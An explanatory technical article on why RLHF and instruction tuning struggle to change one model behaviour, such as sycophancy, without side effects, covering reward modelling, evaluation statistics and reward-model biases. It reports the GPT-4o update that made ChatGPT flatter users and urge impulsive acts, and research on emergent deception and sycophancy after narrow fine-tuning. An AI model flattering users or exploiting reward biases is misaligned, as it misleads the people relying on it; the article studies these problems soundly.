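# The limits of RLHF and instruction tuning for precise control of specific model capabilities

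## What RLHF and instruction tuning are, and what precise control would require

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. In RLHF, a second model that has learned which responses people prefer scores each response the first model writes. Developers apply both methods after the long, expensive first stage of training, and call everything after that stage post-training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have since used RLHF in their own models.

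Both methods change a model broadly, but developers often want precise control, which means changing one behavior without changing anything else. For example, a company's assistant might flatter users by praising weak essays and giving way when someone insists on a falsehood. The company wants the flattery to stop, but the assistant should still write code as well as before, keep its friendly tone, refuse the same requests and know the same chemistry.

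OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to restore the earlier model, which also undid every other change the update had made.

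Even defining "flattery" requires deciding which kinds of agreement count, because users are often right and an assistant should then agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning endorsement of a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A model that learned to contradict everybody would be as far from the intended behavior as one that continued to flatter users.

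### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. During pretraining, developers feed it a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model has learned a lot about facts, grammar and programming, because they all help in predicting text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model might respond by asking for the capital of Germany, because a list of such questions is a plausible continuation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective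 mismatch, because pretraining teaches the model to match the statistics of text rather than to meet users' goals.

Instruction tuning narrows the gap by imitation. The developer collects prompts, writes or gathers a good response to each, and trains the model on the pairs. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

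$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss for an example is the sum, over every token in the response, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token in that position. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. As Lambert points out, pretraining uses the same loss. Instruction tuning uses different data, and developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce responses rather than users' questions.

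The company with the flattering assistant could collect a few thousand prompts in which people show their work, and write a candid response to each. Training on these responses would make candour more likely, but also every other feature they share, including their length, vocabulary, layout and openings. The loss is calculated over tokens, and no token is labelled to show that candour is the trait being taught. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as the behaviourist approach. For example, a model can learn to summarise by imitating summaries people like, without anyone having to state what makes a summary good.

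### From comparisons to a reward

People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF starts from such choices. The instruction-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r$, for a given prompt and response.

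The link between the numbers and the choices is an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a labeller prefers A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns that gap into a probability. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 per cent. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

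That single number has to reflect everything that influenced the labellers. Chaudhari and colleagues list among the assumptions of RLHF that a function can score each piece of behaviour according to the user's aim, and that a neural network can approximate this function. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though labellers also favoured truthful responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement when they graded three such datasets. Labellers chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and by only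 1.5 in the newest set, and the agreement was often warranted. On either finding, a reward model fitted to these data rewards flattery to some degree, in unknown proportion to the qualities the company wants to keep.

In the last step the language model itself trains against the reward. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

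with the second term, like the first, averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected reward: draw a prompt $x$ from the set of training prompts $D$, let the model write a response $y$, score it, and average over many such draws. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the response is now, divided by how probable it was under the reference model. If nothing has changed, the ratio is one everywhere and the divergence is zero. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, each time the model produces it.

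The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.1, that tenfold increase subtracts 0.23 from the reward, so it is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the response higher by more than that. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

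Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which targets the same optimum without a reward model. At that optimum, a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, where the extra term cancels, and fits the language model directly to the labellers' choices.

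Lambert says developers have extended this recipe with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and more recently with a stage that merges several specialised models into one. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million instruction examples, about a million comparisons and about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Some reward models now score individual reasoning steps, but the reward is still usually given for the complete response.

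### What the methods were built for

The three-stage pipeline of instruction tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Researchers had already used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games in 2017 and language models on summarising soon after. Ouyang and colleagues applied these techniques to the whole range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's interface, aiming for a model that was helpful, honest and harmless across that range. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs.

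The methods succeeded at this. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Scores on some standard benchmarks fell, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage. InstructGPT also followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues reported this as one of their most promising results.

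This kind of spread helps when the goal is general helpfulness, because nobody can supervise a model on every task. A developer who wants to change one habit has more reason to be wary of it. If training on English requests changes how the model handles French ones, then training on flattery in essay feedback may change how it handles condolence letters. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with the difficulty of "precise control", but the tests they report measure whether the model's outputs have the desired sentiment or quality. Precise control also requires leaving the model's other behavior unchanged, which Ouyang and colleagues did not design their method to do.

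### What a developer might want to change

Precise control is easier to define if we distinguish behaviours, capabilities and concepts. A *behaviour* is what a model does on a given kind of prompt, such as praising a weak poem when its author asks for an opinion. A *capability* is what a model can do when someone prompts it, or briefly trains it, to do its best. A model that praises the poem may still be able to find its weak lines. A *concept* is a property of inputs or outputs that the model represents internally. For example, a model may represent whether a passage is flattering, and may use that representation both when it flatters and when it explains to a student what is wrong with a courtier's speech.

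A model's behaviour often doesn't reflect everything it is capable of, and much of post-training depends on this gap. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but not to make them. They also want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without repeating it in half of its answers. In sycophancy, the gap may be visible inside the network. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who traced the behaviour to activity in a model's late layers that overrides learned factual knowledge. If that is right in general, a sycophantic assistant often has the correct answer available, and in those cases the company doesn't need to fix the model's knowledge.

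The distinction also matters when a developer wants to get rid of a capability. *Suppression* makes the model rarely use the capability, though it still has it. *Removal* changes the model so that it can regain the capability only by learning it again.

InstructGPT is an example of suppression. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT still had the capability, and a line in the prompt was enough to hide it or bring it out. A hospital that discovered patient records in its model's training text would instead want them removed from the model, so that neither clever questions nor a short round of further training on other material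 could recover them. Anyone who wanted the model to recite the records would have to supply them again.

The company with the flattering assistant should want only to suppress the flattery. A model that had lost the ability to flatter could not write dialogue for a sycophantic character, and would probably be worse at warning a user that a job application sounds fawning.

### What the objectives leave out

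None of the formulas above has an input for any of this. They take in prompts, responses, probabilities and, in RLHF, one score per response. Suppose a labeller prefers a candid reply to a flattering one, and the candid reply is also shorter and cooler in tone. The comparison records only that the labeller preferred one whole response to the other, which is equally consistent with a reward for candour, for brevity or for a cool tone. More comparisons, carefully chosen, can distinguish these possibilities, but the developer first has to realise that they could be confused.

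Using a single score also means that separate aims trade off against one another. For its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had already acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a desirable quality such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Adding user ratings, which seemed to be useful information about general quality, affected sycophancy, which no term in the reward represented separately.

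The objectives also depend only on the model's outputs, not on the computations that produce them. Two models that give the same probabilities to every response on every training prompt get the same reward and the same KL penalty, even if one has lost the ability to flatter and the other has kept it in full but doesn't use it on these prompts. A good score is therefore no evidence that the ability has been removed. The objectives also have no term that specifies an ability to protect, such as skill at chemistry.

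The KL penalty limits change only in the model's outputs on the prompts in $D$. If the company trains only on requests for feedback on essays, the model's answers to tax questions enter neither term of the objective, but they can still change because the same parameters produce every answer. Even on the training prompts, the penalty is a single total. A given shift in probability adds the same amount to the penalty whether it removes a compliment or a needed caveat, so a developer who raises β to preserve the caveats also limits the change he wanted.

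The developer can partly address this by adding prompts on which the old answers should stand, so that training penalizes drift on those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues went further and added a third term to their objective, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. This term is the closest the original method comes to protecting existing abilities, and it protects text prediction in general. Neither step covers an ability that the developer did not think of and that the added text does not exercise.

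Such training need not harm a model's other capabilities just because its objective does not forbid it, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Lambert holds that reinforcement learning "can be done surgically", and cites Tülu 3, which went through a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone and kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks. He also describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in which the KL divergence on the new task's prompts closely predicted how much a model lost on earlier tasks, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with a small divergence. Limiting divergence on the training prompts may therefore do much to help preserve behavior on other prompts indirectly. But this is a pattern observed in the models and tasks that these researchers tried, so the company with the flattering assistant would still have to test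 its own model on the tax questions.

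## Stating the intended change and measuring what else changed

The company with the flattering assistant can't tell whether training changed too much until it has decided what should change and what should stay the same. It should write this down before training starts, because afterwards it could easily choose the tests that gave good results.

### What to write down

The target should be something a tester can count. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measures how often a model changes its answer to a true/false question under pressure from a user. Fine-tuning cut this rate from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. A developer needs both figures, because a model that never changed its answers would have a rate of zero even if those answers were wrong.

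Feedback on essays has no answer key, so the company needs a rubric. The rubric might count a response as flattery if the response praises a quality that an independent grader can't find in the essay. The company also has to decide in advance how to score borderline cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether models seek more resources than a task needs, and counts a hedged reply as a failure. A different rule for hedged replies would change the failure rate for the same responses.

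The company then specifies where the change should apply. It wants candour about essays, poems, business plans and job applications, but doesn't want the change to affect condolence letters, wedding toasts or dialogue for a sycophantic character. Some cases are harder, such as a seven-year-old's first story, and the company has to decide what it wants there before it can call the model's answer right or wrong.

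The company should also list the abilities it wants to protect, and give each one a test and a maximum acceptable loss, such as three points on a chemistry exam.

Finally, the company should state whether it wants suppression or removal, because the two call for opposite test results. An assistant trained to suppress flattery should still be able to write a fawning speech when a tester asks for one outright, but the hospital's testers should be unable to extract the removed patient records by any method they try.

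### Efficacy, specificity, scope and durability

*Efficacy* is how far the intervention changed its target. The developer measures it by running the same test on the model before and after training. The test prompts must be held out of the training data, because a model can learn good answers to particular essays without becoming more candid about others.

*Specificity* is how little else changed. The developer measures it the same way, by testing everything on the protected list before and after the change. The result covers only those abilities, so a developer who never tests Welsh won't notice if the model's Welsh gets worse.

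*Scope* is the range of situations in which the change appears, compared with the range the developer intended. If all the training prompts were about essays, the company should test whether the candour carries over to business plans, as it hopes, and whether it also spreads to condolence letters, where it would be unwanted.

Whether a test detects an unintended change can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers to unrelated test questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have missed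 the change, though Kaplan tried this on only one reasoning model.

*Durability* is how much further training it takes to reverse the change. The developer continues to train the changed model, tests it every few steps, and counts the steps until flattery returns to its old rate. The developer can train on unrelated examples, to test whether a customer might undo the change by accident, or on flattering responses, to test how easily someone could undo it deliberately. The count depends on the learning rate and the number of examples per step, so it is useful mainly for comparing two interventions under identical settings.

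This test is worth running even when nobody intends to undo the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers weakened models' refusals with small amounts of further training, some of it on harmless data. When the aim is to remove a capability, its quick return suggests that it was never gone, which is why researchers also use relearning tests after unlearning.

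### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The company trains its assistant to be candid, then tests the old and new versions on 500 prompts for each measure.

| Measure | Before | After | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of weak essays | 40% | 10% | −30 | 2.6 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5% | 9% | +4 | 1.6 |
| Chemistry exam score | 78% | 76% | −2 | 2.7 |

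Another 500 prompts would have given slightly different rates. The standard error estimates how much the difference between two rates would typically vary for this reason. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ prompts, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Dividing a change by its standard error gives a z-score. If training had no effect, chance would produce a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes this threshold as the conventional standard. The fall in flattery has a z-score of almost 12, far too large to attribute to chance. The rise in refusals has a z-score of 2.5, so it is probably a real side effect that the company needs to fix. The exam result has a z-score of only 0.75, which the company can't distinguish from noise.

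The model may still have become worse at chemistry. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about three. If the company would tolerate a loss of up to three points, the test doesn't show whether the model stayed within that limit. Kaplan recommends that testers who find no change state how large a change they could have missed. By the formula above, the company would need about 3,400 questions for a two-point loss to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

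Comparing the two versions question by question gives a more precise estimate of the change. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both versions answered the same 500 questions, and most questions are either easy for both or hard for both. Suppose the new version got 25 questions wrong that the old one got right, and gained 15 in the other direction, for a net loss of 2 points. The other 460 questions don't affect the difference, and the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison because it reduces noise without requiring more data. The loss is still not distinguishable from zero, but the plausible range now extends only to a loss of about 4.5 points.

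Kaplan also checks the procedure itself with a null test, in which the tester compares two samples of responses from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and if it often isn't, the test is noisier than the formula implies. One common cause is counting near-copies as separate prompts. Kaplan writes six rewordings of each question but treats the question as the unit, so 180 prompts count as 30.

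The refusal result is less certain if it is one of many tests. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), 60 tests at the 5 per cent level produce about three false alarms even when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a z-score has to pass 3.23, and the refusal result is no longer significant. The correction also increases the amount of data needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), correcting for 40 comparisons between models roughly doubled the number of questions needed, and every difference of two points or less remained unresolved. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results instead of the chance of even one.

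A strict correction also makes real damage easier to miss, which is the more serious mistake when a company is checking abilities it promised to protect. A sensible compromise is to treat the first round as a screen, then repeat only the refusal test on 500 new prompts.

### Requested and unrequested changes on one scale

Refusals and exam scores are in different units, so we can't tell from the worked example whether the side effects were large compared with the change the company wanted. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measure the intended change and the side effects on one scale, for the task of rewriting a text on request. They first study control through prompts, then train a model to do better.

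Each text is scored by formula on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space and a request is an arrow from the original text to a target. The main test uses 64 source texts, from news stories to Reddit posts, with 32 targets each. Each request specifies changes to three attributes, such as making the text "slightly" or "much" more formal, and the fourth should stay the same.

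Chang and colleagues split the steering error, which is the distance between the target and the rewritten text, into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. *Orthogonality* measures side effects, and is the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total distance the text moved. Suppose a user asks for text that is 0.4 harder to read, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and also 0.3 more formal. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved 0.42 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

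That example is close to the best result in the study. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects. When users asked for harder text without mentioning formality, formality usually rose too. Median steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this pattern, such as harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that followed it. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

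Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was better prompting, including detailed instructions and an explicit request to change nothing else. Some of these prompts brought the size of the change closer to what the user wanted, but orthogonality stayed high with all of them.

The second, best-of-N sampling, generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the small Llama-3.1-8B beat every larger model's single attempt, with a median orthogonality of 0.673. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely did. Doubling the number of attempts lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031, so the compute needed for further improvement grows quickly.

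The third remedy was reinforcement learning, on the same small model and with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The reward was higher the smaller the steering error, so unlike an ordinary RLHF reward, it penalised a specific side effect directly. Chang and colleagues also trained versions on each half of the error alone. These are the mean results for 1,024 requests on new texts, where lower is better:

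| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for the requested change only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on both parts of the reward made the model much better at delivering the requested change but did not reduce the unrequested one, which went from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting figure is artificially low because the model copied out the source text in 13 per cent of cases before training, which avoided side effects, and it stopped doing so after training. The row for the requested change alone is the most relevant to the flattering assistant. When the reward ignored formality, side effects more than doubled, and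 even the requested change came out worse than with the full reward.

For requests that involve both attributes, side effects rose from 0.216 before training to 0.322 afterwards when the two had to move together, and fell slightly from 0.330 to 0.317 when they had to move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues see the near disappearance of the gap between these requests as a sign of better control, but it closed mainly because the easier requests, where the attributes moved together, got worse.

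Individual rewrites show some new skill. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the trained model was asked for more formal but easier text. It used longer words and compensated by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. In another, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding filler such as "totally", which lengthened the sentences and raised the measured reading level from about grade 10 to grade 13. A human reader might not find that text harder, so some of the measured side effects may come from the readability formulas.

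### Separating old habits, trained behaviour and spread

In the rewriting study, the source text serves as a baseline. Studies of fine-tuned models often lack one, because the researchers test only the finished model and report a single rate of bad behaviour. That rate combines what the model already did, what it learned in the trained domain, and what appeared outside that domain. The company's 9 per cent refusal rate, for example, includes the 5 per cent rate its model had before fine-tuning.

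To separate the three, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as incorrect legal advice or insecure code, and used 3,202 test items to test for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.

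They run the same items on each model before fine-tuning to identify behaviour that was already there. Gemma-3-4B was sycophantic on 48 per cent of the items before fine-tuning, and datasets on other topics barely changed that rate. Ministral-3-14B started at 20 per cent, and the same kinds of data raised its rate to roughly 55 per cent. Without the earlier scores, the two models would look alike, even though fine-tuning substantially changed only one of them.

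Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of the bad behaviour. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. This scaling makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a small change look large. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate was already 70 per cent, so its shift of 0.425 is an increase of only about 13 percentage points.

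To isolate what spread beyond the trained domain, the researchers sort the test items by subject and drop those that match the training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code isn't tested on requests for malware. Two of the datasets train behaviours that the benchmark also measures, sycophancy and hallucination, and for these the researchers report the trained behaviour separately. Gemma-3-12B's sycophancy shifted by 0.832 after training on sycophantic answers and by an average of 0.116 after training on the other datasets. The 0.832 shift shows that the model learned the trained behaviour, and only the 0.116 shift is evidence of spread. The 0.832 figure is rough because it is based on just 71 questions.

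Fine-tuning might also change a model regardless of whether the examples are good or bad. The team therefore trained a second model for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly shifted. The team also tracked general ability and coherence, because a less competent model gives more wrong answers even if its inclinations haven't changed. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shifts overall, also lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

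Even an accurate overall score can hide which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues compared their results with the most common test in this field, which reports one rate from eight open-ended questions. That rate correlated well with the overall size of the change (0.84), but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on wrong mathematics scored zero on the eight questions, although their deception had shifted by 0.31. Kaplan found the same problem in a trial run over seven kinds of behaviour, where two changed but the overall score did not. The company should therefore report each side effect separately.

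EMERGE uses other language models to grade the responses, and their agreement with human labels was only moderate. The team trained each combination only once, so the published error ranges don't include differences between training runs. A company that can afford it should repeat its own training with a different random seed before attributing a side effect to the data.

Qwen3.8-27B had the fewest side effects in the benchmark, with an average shift of 0.001. But when Domingues and colleagues trained it directly on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, those behaviours didn't increase either, at least on the few questions that remained after filtering. They suggest that their training method may have reached only part of the model's unusual architecture. If so, its near-perfect score reflects the training's low efficacy and is weak evidence about whether the model could learn a narrow change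 without side effects.

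## Expressing the intended change in comparisons and demonstrations

The company with the flattering assistant has written down its target and its tests, and now has to turn the target into training data. It needs comparisons for RLHF or DPO, and example responses for instruction tuning. Either kind of data can fit the company's aim perfectly and still fit other aims just as well.

### Which response is better, but not why

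Suppose labellers care about only two things, accuracy and length, and the reward model adds them up:

$$r = w_1 \times \text{accuracy} + w_2 \times \text{length}$$

In every pair the company collects, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and labellers choose it 88 per cent of the time. The gap between the two scores is always $w_1 + w_2$, and in the Bradley–Terry model a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 1.99. The comparisons therefore determine the sum of the two weights but not the value of each.

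| Reward model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Predicted wins for the accurate response when it is longer | Predicted wins when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.99 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Length only | 0 | 1.99 | 88% | 12% |
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 50% |

All three fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. If both weights start at zero, the usual fitting procedure raises them by equal amounts, so they end up equal. This equality comes from the procedure and isn't evidence about the labellers.

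The company then collects pairs in which the accurate response is one unit *shorter*. Labellers choose the accurate response in 73 per cent of these, so $w_1 - w_2$ is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Combining the two equations gives $w_1 \approx 1.49$ and $w_2 \approx 0.50$. With 100 pairs of each kind, the standard error of $w_2$ would be about 0.19. The company could be fairly sure that its labellers favour length, but $w_2$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.87.

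A model trained against this reward could gain as much from three extra units of length as from one unit of accuracy. The new pairs reveal the labellers' preference for length, but the company still has to decide whether it shares that preference. If it doesn't, it has to overrule them, for example by subtracting 0.5 × length from the reward.

Real responses differ in many more than two ways, and comparisons can separate only the attributes that vary within pairs. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls these attributes a dataset's *measurable preferences* and finds that they depend heavily on how developers generate the responses. The responses in the PRISM dataset came from 21 different models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they refuse. For the Community Alignment dataset, a single model was asked for four responses with diverse values, and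 these differ more in content. If the company's assistant flatters the author in both responses to an essay, the labeller's choice gives no information about flattery.

### Matching problems in demonstrations

Demonstrations raise a similar problem, since instruction tuning teaches every feature that the example responses share. If the company's editors respond candidly to essays that are all weak, the rule "always criticise" fits every example. The editors therefore need to include strong essays and praise them as they deserve, and to vary the length, tone and layout of their responses independently of how critical the responses are.

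Similar coincidences occur in ordinary datasets. *Focus on This, Not That!* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled positive or negative, in which the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive ones. A model can label those sentences correctly by recognising the name. The paper also cites earlier findings that part of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning comes from learning answer formats, which would explain why some tuned models fail on tasks in an unfamiliar format.

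A model can pick up a habit from a small share of its training examples. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts in an instruction-tuning dataset to mention goblins. For 5 per cent of the prompts in a second dataset, they added comparisons in which only the preferred response mentioned goblins. After training on both, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. (OpenAI had seen its own models mention such creatures unprompted.) Cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict also spread from equally small shares of the data.

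### Length, flattery and formatting in reward models

Researchers use pairs like the company's second batch, in which they control what varies, to find out which attributes a reward model has learned to reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one attribute, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the original and a rewrite, so that any other effects of rewriting would cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores from four reward models.

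The reward models scored the list-formatted version higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent. People also tended to like lists, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, so a high rate isn't necessarily an error. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across all five attributes, exaggerating the attribute correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

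Their training data offer a likely explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a list, labellers chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In ordinary data, lists and jargon often accompany better answers, so a reward model can learn to reward them for their own sake, as in the first batch of the worked example.

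The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A company that replaces its human labellers with a model like these could therefore increase the flattery it wants to remove.

Developers can also overcorrect a reward model's bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training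 data to eliminate the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. All five also favoured confident wording. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

RLHF can then magnify whatever the reward model has learned. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that RLHF turned a slight bias towards length in the comparisons into a much larger one in the trained model's responses. In the worked example, length contributes only a quarter of the reward gap when the accurate response is also longer. But training reinforces any response that scores highly, and adding words may be much easier than becoming more accurate.

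### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added user ratings to the reward for its April 2025 update. The reward combines signals about whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the company's published rules, and the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the answer for being right or for being agreeable.

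A hypothetical example shows how adding such a signal can reverse the incentive to flatter. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering response, and user ratings add 0.6 points. If the two are weighted equally, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If user ratings carry 70 per cent of the weight, flattery raises the total by 0.12 points, so training encourages it even though each signal scores it the same as before.

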